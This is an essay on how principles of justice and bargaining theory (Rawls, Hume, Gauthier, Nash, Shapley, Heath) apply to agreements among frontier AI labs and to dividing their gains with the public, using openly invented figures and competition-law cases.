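The leading labs have roughly equal financial resources, though smaller labs have less. Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at broadly similar sums, and Google can pay for its AI work from advertising. Rawls's condition depends more on whether a lab that gets ahead can stay there. Between March 2024 and March 2025, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each reached first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to Stanford University's AI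 Index for 2025, the gap in score between the first and tenth models on that ranking fell from 11.9 per cent to 5.4 per cent in about a year.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, make it even harder to keep a lead. According to the same Stanford report, the best closed model's advantage over the best open one on Chatbot Arena shrank from 8 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. DeepSeek's open model R1, released in January 2025, came close to matching a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

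This evidence is old for a fast-moving field, and it mostly concerns which answers people liked. A lab could match its rivals on chat but be far ahead at finding security holes or doing AI research. Anyone applying the test today should check how many months rivals took to match each ability that would let one lab dominate, and whether that delay is growing. Rough equality could end quickly if a lab's own systems sped up its research so much that rivals could not catch up.

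Labs are also vulnerable to each other. They hire away each other's staff and undercut each other's prices, and an accident at one may bring stricter laws for all. Anthropic rents computing from Google, which competes with it and owns some of its shares. But this vulnerability is milder than the kind Hobbes had in mind, which was the danger of being killed. A lab that loses may go bankrupt, but its staff can find other jobs and another company can buy its computers.

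Chips, electricity and experienced researchers are scarce. Scarcity is less obvious in a finished model because copying it costs almost nothing, although running it takes chips and power. A lab may have good reasons to keep a model to itself, such as safety or recovering its costs, but it can't cite a shortage of copies.

The labs' aims differ too. They compete for many of the same customers, and they disagree about how dangerous their systems are and whether to let people download them. Each lab also judges the safety of its own product, and Rawls expected self-interest to distort such judgements.

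So the circumstances of justice hold fairly well among the leading labs, but much less well between a lab and the public. A freelancer who loses her work to a chatbot can't block OpenAI's plans, and neither can the islanders with no data centres. On Hume's account, people in that position could ask for kindness but not for justice.

People's lack of power over AI labs doesn't show that labs owe them nothing. Rawls denied that sharing benefits according to each party's power to threaten was a conception of justice at all. Hume remarked that Europeans' superior power over the people they called Indians had tempted the Europeans to abandon all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. He also thought the boundaries of justice widen as separate societies begin to deal with each other and see the advantage of common rules. On that view, justice covers many of ChatGPT's users but might not cover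 someone who faces its dangers without ever using it. The circumstances of justice explain why labs can easily make rules with one another, but they are a poor guide to who should have a say in those rules.

### Where the comparison fails

In a society of millions, usually little changes if one member refuses to take part, but there are only a few frontier AI labs. If one of a thousand equal sellers leaves a market, supply falls by 0.1 per cent, whereas if one of five leaves, it falls by 20 per cent and the other four will probably change their plans. Each lab can hold out for better terms because an agreement without it may be useless. Being few also makes it easier for labs to reach an agreement and watch each other. It also means that a lab can't excuse itself, as an ordinary polluter can, by saying that its own contribution makes no difference.

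Unlike people, labs can also merge and split. Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Microsoft hired most of the staff of the lab Inflection in 2024. If an agreement gives each lab an equal share, two labs lose a share by merging and one gains a share by splitting, even if the same people keep doing the same work. Rawls's parties also choose principles permanently, but a lab founded next year will not have signed the agreement, and the existing labs may have written it to keep new labs out.

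The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it forms aims and judgements and acts on them fairly consistently. It isn't always possible to work out its view by counting what its members think. Suppose three directors will release a system only if it is both safe and legal:

| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Release it? |
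|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the company's three directors think the system is safe and two think it is legal, yet two oppose releasing it. The company needs a procedure for turning these views into one decision. If it votes separately on safety and legality and acts on the results, it will release the system despite the majority's opposition. It makes sense to hold the company responsible for the release and for choosing that procedure, as well as to blame any director who was careless.

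But an agent that can have duties doesn't automatically have the claims of a person. A lab can't go hungry, fall ill or grieve. Its gains go to owners, staff or users as money or useful products, and its losses leave some of them worse off. List and Pettit accept that organisations may have rights, but only where this is good for individual people. A lab's complaint that a rule is unfair to it can therefore be judged by finding out whose lives would be worse under the rule and comparing their complaints with other people's.

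Treating labs as individuals also counts some people several times. An investor with shares in three labs would have three representatives at the talks, while a farmer who owns no shares would have none. A lab can also sign an agreement without everyone inside it agreeing. For example, on matters that go to shareholders, "Anthropic agrees" can mean that its seven co-founders agree.

Another difference is that labs already operate under governments. Rawls's parties choose the most basic rules of their society, and he meant these rules to regulate every later agreement. A deal between labs is one of those later agreements. A government can also tax, fine or close a lab.

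This also weakens an argument executives sometimes make, that a careful lab has to keep racing because careless ones will go ahead without it. Hume thought that a virtuous man who fell among ruffians, far from any law or government, could do whatever would protect him. But labs operate under governments and can ask for a law that binds their competitors too, and a lab that campaigns against such a law has a weaker claim to be the virtuous man. The executives' argument is stronger across borders, since a US law doesn't bind a lab in Hangzhou.

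The last difference, and the most serious for a theory of fairness, is that most of the people an agreement between labs would affect are absent when the labs make it. Rawls dealt with this by making sure that somebody represented every position in society, as well as future generations. A lab's directors mainly represent its owners. They may care about everyone else, but people with no vote can't remove them if they stop caring.

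### A fair deal between labs can be unjust to outsiders

Two equally strong labs could negotiate honestly, split the gains equally and keep their word in a deal to raise the price of their chatbots by $10 a month. If 100 million subscribers stayed, they would pay the labs an extra $12 billion a year. The subscribers would have a complaint against both labs, even though neither lab would have one against the other.

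In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath explains why this is common. Sellers who compete on price are in a trap much like that of two labs that both release without testing. Each cuts its price to win customers, the others follow, and all earn less. Morality ordinarily helps people escape such traps by cooperating, but society deliberately keeps sellers in this one because other people benefit. Buyers pay less, and prices show everyone else how scarce things are. If sellers keep a price artificially high, they mislead investors into producing more of something that isn't in short supply.

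The same reasoning shows when labs should cooperate. For Heath, competition is healthy if it benefits outsiders more than it harms the competitors. When athletes train harder, their rivals have to as well, and spectators see better races. Steroid use also forces rivals to follow, but it ruins the athletes' health. A race between labs to make a model cheaper or more accurate resembles training. A race to skip safety tests is worse than steroid use because it may hurt people outside the race. An agreement to test first could therefore benefit outsiders, whereas the agreement on prices takes money from them, although both help labs avoid competition that leaves them all worse off.

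Competition law draws a similar distinction, but not always in the same place. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal without examining its effects, but weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements. Good intentions are not enough to make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court rejected any defence based on the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. Labs that agreed to release systems more slowly would have to show that they were not just protecting themselves from competition.

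European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with an exception under four conditions. The agreement has to improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only restrictions it needs, and leave substantial competition in place. Two cases show how this works:

- In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree that they would stop making or importing the least efficient washing machines. Buyers had less choice, but they would save on electricity, and power stations would pollute less.
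- In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. With Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the scheme, they had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

An agreement between labs to test for at least six months would resemble the washing-machine case. If they also agreed that none of them would test for longer or offer customers a safer system than the others, it would begin to look like the diesel case. Labs in doubt can ask a government to make the rule instead. American companies are allowed to lobby together for a law even if it would limit competition, and legislators can then listen to people who were not at the labs' meeting. This can lead to a fairer rule, but it may not, since the labs may be the only ones who understand the draft.

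A commenter on Jade Leung's talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* suggests a sensible division of this work. The commenter thinks companies are well placed to help develop standards that laws may later use, but doesn't expect them to be the best judges of how to change antitrust law.

### Four better models

The table lists four things that labs may resemble if they are not like individuals in a society, and the duties that each comparison would imply.

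| Model | What labs owe one another | What labs owe the public |
|---|---|---|
| Associations under Rawls's basic structure | Respect for each other's legal rights and contracts | Obedience to just laws, taxes, and support for fair institutions |
| Peoples | Keeping treaties and leaving each other alone | Respect for human rights, and little else directly |
| Competing firms | Hard but honest competition | Not profiting from people's ignorance or passing costs on to them |
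| A cartel | Keeping the deal, as its members see it | Ending any deal that enriches members at outsiders' expense |

Rawls thought of churches, universities and firms as associations that could largely run their own affairs within just laws. Treating AI labs this way correctly subjects their agreements to rules that everyone has a claim to shape. The difference principle then governs tax and company law, not a lab's own pay scales.

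The duties are heavier than they may sound. Gabriel argues that for groups that create technology, the ordinary duty to support just institutions becomes "duties of deployment". Rawls didn't count the media as part of the basic structure, yet he thought society had to organise them so that citizens could have a fair influence on politics. Gabriel's reasoning would apply to a chatbot that millions of people consult before they vote. He also takes up the political theorist Langdon Winner's view that citizens should be consulted when a technology affects them enough, whether or not it belongs to the basic structure. One might object that this leaves too little room for private experiments. Gabriel replies that people aren't free if companies can impose a technology on them without giving them a say.

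The model's weakness is that it depends on institutions strong enough to govern the association. Unlike a chess club, an AI lab can threaten to move its data centres abroad. A lab that writes the regulations meant to restrain it is no longer an ordinary association, even if its legal form is the same. The public of one country also can't rely on another country's tax system to give it a share of the benefits.

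**Peoples.** In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined a second agreement, in which representatives of whole peoples choose rules for dealing with one another. Treating labs like peoples has some appeal, because labs are also few, differ greatly in size, act through representatives, and have no world government above them all.

Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, gives some support to this comparison, though she doesn't use Rawls's theory. In this 2018 talk, she argued that AI moves too fast for legislation, that governments lack expertise, and that multinational companies already work on the scale of the problem. She thought firms could lead in the early stages because bad regulation, angry customers and global instability would cost them money. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, began screening customers for dangerous requests before screening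 became American policy. But she also said that companies can't pass laws, that their interests can diverge from the public's, and that others often need to check whether they keep their promises.

Those reservations are a good reason to limit the model to what labs in different countries owe one another, such as keeping an agreement to warn each other about a dangerous flaw. A people's citizens live under its institutions and share a political life, whereas a lab's customers can cancel a subscription but can't vote out its leaders, and somebody can buy the whole company. If labs were like peoples, governments would have to respect their independence as they respect other countries' borders, but being large or international doesn't entitle a company to that protection.

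**Competing firms.** The legal scholar Rauterberg (2016) describes two standard views: that managers should serve shareholders within the limits of the law, and that they should balance the interests of everyone the company affects, including staff, customers and suppliers. Heath rejects both in favour of what he calls the market failures approach.

Heath distinguishes relations within a company from relations between companies in a market. Managers have power over staff and are responsible for shareholders' money, so they owe both groups loyalty and care. A company has no duty to advance a rival's interests, so OpenAI may win every one of Anthropic's customers with a better product. But it may not sabotage Anthropic's computers, lie about its models or exploit a loophole that defeats the purpose of a rule, even if a rival did so first.

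Markets turn selfishness to good use only when buyers know what they are buying, prices include the harm done to others, and no seller has too much control over the market. In 1994 some Hungarian paprika makers ground old paint, much of it containing lead, into their product to improve its colour, and competitors copied them to keep up. Doctors eventually traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to the paprika. Under Heath's approach, the paprika makers were wrong to take advantage of customers who couldn't see the paint, and a lab does something similar if it hides a failed safety test. A review of Heath's 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that he objects to exploiting market imperfections, not to seeking a profit.

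The sport analogy gives the best account of what labs owe one another, and it explains why duties to rivals can be weaker than duties to the public. It deals less well with danger. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that harms people risk voluntarily are importantly different from those they risk involuntarily. A boxer has agreed to risk injury, but the people an escaped AI system might hurt have not agreed to that risk.

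Heath can answer that they are outsiders, and that labs must not pass costs on to them. The review quotes him as saying that if companies paid all the costs they impose and charged customers accordingly, nobody could ask more of them on the environment. That works for pollution, where one can at least estimate a price. But a lab can't pay for a catastrophe that does more damage than the lab is worth, and nobody would be left to compensate if the catastrophe killed everyone.

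The demand that a lab accept defeat rather than cheat also has a problem. An honest skater who loses to a cheat bears most of the loss, but if a careful lab drops out, everyone else may be left with the careless one. This is a serious argument for labs, but it depends on whether a careful lab that stays in the race makes its rivals more careful or only gives them another reason to hurry. A lab that relies on this argument should be able to point to something its rivals do differently because of the lab's presence.

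Finally, Heath's approach aims to prevent waste and harm, but an efficient market can still leave some people with almost nothing. His approach gives no particular reason for Anthropic to hand over 5 per cent of its shares. An argument for that has to draw on the law and the institutions in which the market operates, as the association model does.

Agreements between AI labs can turn them into a cartel. The Business Ethics Blog discusses a similar risk in a post about Canada's three big phone companies, which wanted to keep the American company Verizon out. It argues that a company may drive its rivals out of business by being more efficient, but may not ethically try to limit competition. A lab crosses that line if it supports a licence whose main effect is to price out every newcomer.

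Suspicion of cartels is useful whenever labs meet in private, but someone who regards every agreement as a conspiracy will also oppose sharing information about a security flaw or testing for biological weapons. Two useful tests for each term of an agreement are whether the labs would still want it if it didn't protect them from competitors, and whether outsiders would accept it if they knew what the labs know.

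For most purposes, then, a designer should treat labs as competing firms when they deal with one another and as associations when they deal with the public. The treaty-like rules between peoples help only where no shared government can make the rule, and they don't protect a lab from its own government. In every case the lab can have duties, but its claims have to come from the interests of people.

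### Signs that someone is using the wrong model

A proposal rarely states which model it relies on. These signs usually give it away:

- **It counts a lab's consent as if it were a citizen's.** "All the leading developers have agreed" is evidence that the terms suit leading developers. It doesn't replace the agreement of the people who would bear the risk.
- **Its shares change with the number of companies.** If a lab could get a larger share by turning itself into two companies, the proposal is giving weight to legal paperwork.
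- **Its rules fit only the present members.** Rawls required principles to avoid proper names and descriptions rigged to have the same effect. A rule that exempts "any company that trained a system above this size before June 2026" may be a list of names in disguise.
- **It reports harm to a lab without saying who is worse off.** A fall in profits may hurt pensioners who own shares, or it may mean cheaper software for a hospital.
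- **It asks for independence because labs are global.** Working in many countries is a reason for those countries to cooperate on rules, and gives the company no right to be its own regulator.
- **It calls every joint rule either safety or collusion.** A single agreement can contain a useful testing requirement and an unjustified limit on sales, and a regulator can allow the first while banning the second.

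## Fixing the starting point and dividing the gains

Dividing the gains from a deal requires knowing each party's baseline, which is what it may call its own if there is no deal. The gains, called the cooperative surplus, are what the parties get together by agreeing, beyond the sum of their baselines. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (2009) calls Gauthier's theory of justice partial because it covers only this surplus. Each party keeps its baseline before the surplus is divided, so a party that can enlarge its baseline usually ends up with more, even under an even-handed rule.

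In this invented case, the parties are two labs and the public, which for now counts as one party represented by a government. The figures are in billions of dollars a year and include the money value of safety and useful services as well as profits. The labs can save money by sharing research, and the public can offer electricity, hospital records and legal permission.

| Who cooperates | What they secure in total |
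|---|---|
| Lab A alone | 30 |
| Lab B alone | 20 |
| The public alone | 10 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and the public | 60 |
| B and the public | 40 |
| All three | 120 |

The baselines add up to 60, so an agreement among all three produces a surplus of 60.

### Equal division, Nash and Gauthier

The simplest rule gives each party a third of the surplus. Each gains 20, so lab A ends up with 50, lab B with 40 and the public with 30.

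Two theories of bargaining lead to the same figures. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers will settle on the outcome that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Here that product is

(A's share − 30) × (B's share − 20) × (the public's share − 10),

where the shares add up to 120. When several numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal, so each party gains 20 and the product is 8,000. If lab A took 5 more from the public, it would fall to 25 × 20 × 15 = 7,500.

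Gauthier described a bargain in which each party first makes a claim and then a concession. Lab A claims the most it could get without pushing anyone below their baseline, which is 120 − 20 − 10 = 90. Its relative concession is the part of its hoped-for gain that it gives up:

(claim − share) ÷ (claim − baseline).

If lab A settles for 50, it concedes (90 − 50) ÷ (90 − 30), or two thirds. Lab B, which claims 80 and settles for 40, and the public, which claims 70 and settles for 30, also concede two thirds each. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Under any other division of the 120, someone would concede more than two thirds.

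This agreement between the rules depends on the parties being able to transfer gains freely, as they can with money. Trockel (2005), in *In What Sense Is the Nash Solution Fair?*, notes that under this condition Nash's solution and several of its rivals coincide for any two parties. The rules can give different divisions when something limits the transfers. Suppose one lab and the public could gain 60 together, but a law prevents the public from receiving more than 40. Nash's solution is still 30 each, because the cap only excludes divisions that the parties would not have chosen anyway. Under Gauthier's rule, the public can now claim only 40 while the lab claims 60, so the lab gets 36 and the public 24. A lab that expected to bargain under Gauthier's rule would therefore have a reason to lobby for a cap like this one, which looks harmless because it still allows an equal split.

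Nash's solution has a different weakness. He measured gains in utility, a scale that reflects how a party ranks outcomes and how willing it is to gamble on them. Suppose the lab cares equally about every billion, while the public badly needs the first few, so that the public's utility is the square root of the money it gains. Nash's solution then gives the lab 40 billion of a 60 billion surplus and the public only 20 billion. The public gets the smaller share because its need makes it more afraid of ending up with nothing.

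In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) defends Nash's solution but agrees that it has no merit as an ethical idea. He uses it to predict what self-interested bargainers would do under certain ideal conditions. Trockel sees some fairness in it because it protects each side from exploitation by the other, much as perfect competition would. That is a good reason to admire the solution as a model, but it is of little use to a government that faces a handful of labs rather than a perfectly competitive market.

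Binmore also criticises Gauthier's argument for equal concessions. Gauthier reasoned that no rational person can expect another to make a concession that he would not make himself. Binmore replies that this might hold for people in equivalent circumstances, but that Gauthier never shows why giving up the same proportion of their possible gains makes their circumstances equivalent. A lab that gives up two thirds of its possible gain may have to cancel a product, while a health service that gives up the same proportion may have to close a hospital.

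Part of the difficulty is that neither rule compares how much good the gains do. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that some bargaining rules, including Nash's, treat utilities as numbers with no concrete meaning, while others, such as the egalitarian rule, need a common measure. Anyone who defends 20 each as an equal benefit has compared how much good the money does each party, because only the sums of money are certain to be equal.

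### The Shapley value

Equal division also ignores what the parties could gain in pairs. Lab A and the public gain 20 by cooperating without lab B, while B gains only 10 by cooperating with either of them. It seems odd for B to gain as much as the others from the full agreement.

Gauthier himself held that nobody may claim gains that the others could make without them. Under that limit, lab A can claim only 80, because B and the public could make 40 without it. B and the public can each claim 60. Minimax relative concession then gives about 51.4 to A, 37.1 to B and 31.4 to the public. The rule therefore matches equal division only if every party may claim the whole surplus.

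The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains that takes account of every possible group. The parties join the agreement one at a time, and each receives whatever it adds to the total when it joins. Since that amount depends on the order in which they join, each party's final share is its average over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | Lab A adds | Lab B adds | The public adds |
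|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, public | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A, public, B | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| B, A, public | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B, public, A | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Public, A, B | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Public, B, A | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| **Average (the Shapley value)** | **51.7** | **36.7** | **31.7** |

Harsanyi found another way to get these numbers that shows more clearly where they come from. Each group has a "dividend", the value that only this group creates. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calculates it as the group's total minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. Labs A and B together have a dividend of 60 − 30 − 20 = 10. A and the public have 20, B and the public have 10, and the remaining 20 requires all three. The members of each group share its dividend equally, so lab A gets 30 + 5 + 10 + 6.7, or about 51.7.

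Shapley also showed that his value is the only one to meet four conditions, which *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) lists. The shares must add up to the whole, and parties that contribute equally must receive equal shares. A party that adds nothing to any group must not affect what the others get. Finally, if one agreement combines two separate projects, each party's share must equal the sum of its shares in the two.

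These conditions sound fair, but they don't determine what counts as a contribution. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) studies how to pay publishers when an AI system uses their pages to answer a question. One rule splits the payment equally, while another pays whoever first broke the news. The paper proves that both are Shapley values, each for a different definition of what a group of publishers is worth. So a lab that says it used the Shapley value must still explain what it measured. The Shapley value also gives nothing to people who contribute nothing, which is a serious objection that needs separate treatment.

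*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, which looks for a way to pay the people whose work goes into AI-generated content, raises a different objection. Under the Shapley value, a group may receive less than it could make by itself, so its members would do better to leave. The core is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to leave. All the divisions so far are in the core. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) notes that the Shapley value is always in the core if the game is convex, which means that a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it.

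But suppose the two labs could make 110 without the public, instead of 60. Equal division still gives them 90 together, and the Shapley value gives them 105, so they would reject both. To keep them in the agreement, the public would have to accept 10, which is what it had with no deal. We can use the core to predict whether a deal will last, but not to judge whether the labs should have been able to make 110 in the first place. They may have reached that figure only by leaving the public to bear some of their costs.

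### Who may start ahead

Suppose that, in the original figures, the public has only 10 because the labs are racing to release systems they haven't tested properly. The race causes the public 25 a year in expected harm, 15 from lab A and 10 from lab B, and neither lab pays for it. Without the race, the public would have 35.

Gauthier rejected two common ways of fixing the baseline because he thought both allowed people to profit from bad behaviour. The economist James Buchanan started from what people would have if they all pursued only their own interests. Harsanyi started from the threat point, which is the outcome if talks fail and each side does whatever most strengthens its bargaining position. Gauthier's own condition, the proviso, forbids anyone to improve their position by worsening someone else's. He adapted it from John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough,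 and as good" for others.

Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, explains that applying it means comparing a person's situation with what she could have expected if the other party had been absent. By this test, a lab that keeps a useful medical model to itself fails to help patients but doesn't make them worse off. If the lab leaks their records, it does make them worse off and owes them full compensation, which is enough to leave them with no net loss, but not a share of whatever it earned by harming them.

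Compensation moves 25 from the labs to the public before the bargaining begins. The table compares the three baselines, with the surplus divided equally in each. The threat point is what each side would get if the labs withdrew services people depend on and the government restricted the labs' electricity.

| Starting point | Baselines (A, B, public) | Surplus | Final shares (A, B, public) |
|---|---|---|---|
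| Each acts in its own interest | 30, 20, 10 | 60 | 50, 40, 30 |
| Each carries out its threats | 25, 15, −10 | 90 | 55, 45, 20 |
| Gauthier's proviso | 15, 10, 35 | 60 | 35, 30, 55 |

Correcting the baseline gives the public 25 more, whereas replacing equal division with the Shapley value changes no party's share by more than about 3.3. On the uncorrected baseline, the public ends up with 30, which is triple the 10 it starts with but 5 less than it would have had if the labs had never raced.

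Some rules make the baseline matter even more. If the parties share the surplus in proportion to their baselines, each doubles what it started with. The uncorrected shares are then 60, 40 and 20, and the corrected ones are 30, 20 and 70. The economist Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two views of fairness lead to different results, each side picks the one that favours it. He had negotiated over $5 million in savings with a partner 2,000 times as large as his own side. A split in proportion to size would have left his side with about $2,500, compared with $2.5 million under an equal split.

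In Gauthier's main statement of the proviso, as Lehning quotes it, people may make someone else worse off only to avoid becoming worse off themselves through dealing with that same person. A lab therefore can't excuse harming the public by saying that its rival would otherwise have overtaken it, because that loss would have come from dealing with the rival.

Lab A has a better reply, which is that without it, lab B would still have released an untested system and the public would have been no safer. B can say the same about A. If we apply the proviso to one lab at a time, we could then conclude that neither made anyone worse off, although together they did 25 of damage. This problem is especially likely in an industry with a few close rivals. The sensible remedy is to ask what the public would have had without the race as a whole, and then divide what is owed between the labs.

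Treating the public as one person is also misleading here, because a figure of 25 for the whole public can include people who should receive compensation even though their neighbours are better off.

### Objections to the proviso

Gauthier's baseline is fairer to the public, but labs may not accept it. Binmore finds the arguments for it ad hoc. Gauthier dismissed threats as idle because rational bargainers reach agreement and so never carry them out. Binmore replies that the terms they agree on still depend on what would have happened without an agreement. If a lab can credibly threaten to move its data centres abroad, a government will take the threat into account whether or not the proviso allows it. The proviso is therefore more useful for judging a deal than for predicting one.

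Lehning objects that Gauthier's proviso doesn't come from an agreement. Gauthier gives people rights to their talents and possessions before the bargaining starts, so the bargain builds on any inequality in those rights. Lehning thinks the parties should first have to agree on the rights themselves.

This matters most for things that nobody made. Gauthier allowed a person to take land if others were left at least as well off as before, and he thought latecomers had no complaint just because someone else had got there first. Lehning answers with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that this rule compares private ownership only with leaving the land open to everyone. If people had owned the land jointly from the start, nobody could have taken any of it without the others' permission.

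Lehning also notes that Gauthier accepted in his own book that if all goods were in fixed supply, each person should take only an equal share. Lehning points out that the supply of land is generally fixed. The capacity of an electricity grid is also fixed in the short run. Under a first-come rule, the baseline for the data centres that reached the front of the queue in West London would include their grid connections. If residents had started with equal shares in the grid, the data centres would have had to buy capacity from them, and the payment would have been part of the residents' baseline.

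### How many parties there are

If the two labs merge, the new company can make 60 without the public, while the public still has 10. The surplus falls to 50, and an equal division gives each side 25, so the company ends up with 85 and the public with 35.

The merger reduces the labs' combined share from 90 to 85 and raises the public's from 30 to 35, only because there are now two parties instead of three. The Shapley value has the same problem, since it gives the labs 88.3 and the public 31.7 before the merger, and 85 and 35 after it.

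Splitting a company has the opposite effect. Suppose lab A divides into two companies that can make 15 each alone and still make 30 together. Four parties now share the surplus of 60, so each gains 15. The two halves of lab A get a total of 60 instead of 50, lab B gets 35, and the public's share falls from 30 to 25.

One could remove this incentive by treating all the labs, however many there are, as one side and letting them divide their share among themselves. Labs could then no longer change the public's share by restructuring. But dividing the parties into labs and public is itself a choice, and the public might reasonably object that eight billion people count only as much as two companies. A designer who has to count parties should therefore do so only for gains that depend on each party's agreement.

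### The difference principle when taking more shrinks the total

Rawls's difference principle avoids some of these problems because it doesn't separate a surplus from the total. According to Lehning, Rawls saw no sense in working out how much better off people are than they would have been outside society and adjusting their benefits to match. Everyone is born into an existing society, and their talents are useful only within it. The whole 120 can therefore be distributed under rules that benefit the worst-off.

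If the total stayed at 120 whatever the rules, and the three parties were three people, the difference principle would give each of them 40. But labs may build less if they keep less. Suppose that when the public takes a share t of the total, the total becomes 120(1 − t²). The public then receives

120 × t × (1 − t²).

| Public's share (t) | Total | Public receives | Labs keep |
|---|---|---|---|
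| 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 112.5 | 28.1 | 84.4 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.58 | about 80 | about 46 | about 34 |
| 0.75 | 52.5 | 39.4 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public's take peaks where 1 − 3t² = 0, or t = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Any larger share would leave the public with less because the total would shrink too quickly. If the public includes the worst-off people and the money reaches them, the difference principle supports raising the public's share to this point and no further. The labs' remaining 34 is justified because the worst-off would lose if the labs kept any less.

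Gauthier thought Rawls's theory treated more productive people unfairly, since it rewards them only as a means of helping others. Lehning considers this a misreading. Under Rawls's theory, people are entitled to whatever they earn under fair public rules, and those who contribute more can earn more if their work also benefits the least advantaged. But they can't claim a share that they worked out before the rules existed.

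Harsanyi's objection has some force near the peak. When the public's share rises from 0.50 to 0.58, the public gains about 1 and the labs lose about 11. That may be acceptable if wealthy shareholders bear the loss. But if the loss reduces research into a disease, the worst-off may lose more than the table shows, and the calculation should include that loss.

Cohen objected to the incentive itself, arguing that talented people who really accepted the difference principle wouldn't demand extra pay for work they could do just as well without it. His argument helps separate two reasons why the total might fall after a levy. A lab may have to build less because it can no longer pay for chips, or its owners may be able to pay but prefer to move abroad. In the second case, the owners cause the reduction that they then cite as a reason for a lower levy. A government may have to allow for both, but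 only the first is evidence that labs need the money.

Labs also have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they would respond. If they persuaded the government that the total would be 120(1 − t)³, which falls much faster, the government would choose t = 0.25, where the public's take would seem to peak, and would collect about 28 instead of 46. The corrected bargain gave the public 55, which is more than any choice of t can raise here. Giving the public that much would require a method that discourages the labs less than taking a share of everything they produce.

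### Who could measure all this

Dividing the gains equally among three parties requires four figures: the three baselines and the total. The Shapley value requires seven, one for each possible group. With ten parties, equal division requires 11 figures and the Shapley value requires 1,023, nearly all of which describe agreements that never took place.

Accountants can measure a lab's profits, and courts already estimate what customers would have paid if companies had not fixed prices. A competition authority could use similar methods to estimate what a lab would earn without public electricity or data. It would need access to the lab's contracts and internal forecasts, because the lab knows its alternatives far better than anyone else and gains by overstating them. If lab A convinces the others that its baseline is 33 instead of 30, it gets 2 more under equal division but only 1 more under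 the Shapley value. This favours the Shapley value, provided the lab can't also make up the figures for groups.

The expected harm is much harder to estimate. A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 2,500 gives an expected harm of 25. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the harm is 2.5 and the public's corrected share is 32.5. If it is 4 per cent, the harm is 100 and the share is 130, which is more than the whole agreement produces, so the labs would make a net loss. Experts who disagree this much about the danger can't settle the baseline to the nearest billion, so a proposal that gives one exact figure deserves suspicion. Whether the labs may impose the danger at all, even if they pay for it, is a separate question.

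Although the exact baseline is uncertain, one can work out which baseline a proposal assumes. If a surplus of 60 is divided equally and the public gains 20, its baseline is its share minus 20. Labs that offer the public 15 are therefore assuming that it would have −5 without them. To justify the offer, they must defend that figure or argue that the surplus is smaller, rather than just call the offer generous.

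It also helps to vary the date from which gains and losses are counted. A lab that starts counting today treats everything it has already taken as its own, including data it copied and grid capacity it reserved. If starting five years earlier changes the result substantially, the lab should explain why its date is the right one. The starting point also matters when a lab offers to test its systems more carefully in return for lower taxes. If its poorly tested systems were exposing people to uncompensated harm, the lab is charging the public for protection it should have had from the start.

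A proposal can also skew the starting point by counting only one side's alternatives. An executive, for example, may count the profits her company could make by moving abroad but leave out what the government could earn by selling the same electricity to someone else. This raises the company's baseline and lowers the public's before anyone has discussed how to share the gains.

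## Weighing contribution, and the claims of those who contribute nothing

A bargain rewards people for what they can add from now on. Much of the public's case against the labs concerns what people have already added, since the labs trained their models on text, code and science that others produced. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Iason Gabriel and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They mean that people should actually receive goods, services or money, not just an opportunity they may be unable to use. They base two of their arguments on what they call the global tree of knowledge.

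### What labs owe for knowledge and other inputs

The argument from inheritance starts with the fact that every invention builds on earlier ones. Einstein built on Newton's work, and AI relies on logic that Leibniz and Boole developed. People could use this work because scientists shared it and broadly followed a norm, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, that whoever draws on the common stock of knowledge should add to it. A lab that draws on this stock therefore owes something back. Scientists usually meet this obligation by publishing, but publishing the design of a dangerous system could do more harm than good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that a lab could then contribute in other ways, such as by providing useful tools or investing in the education and health of the people who will carry science on.

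They illustrate the stakes with two inventions. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, invented forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than a century to protect their business. Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, independently invented a similar device and published it in 1723, and within a decade it was part of standard practice. Volvo, by contrast, charged other carmakers no royalties for copying the three-point seat belt that its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959.

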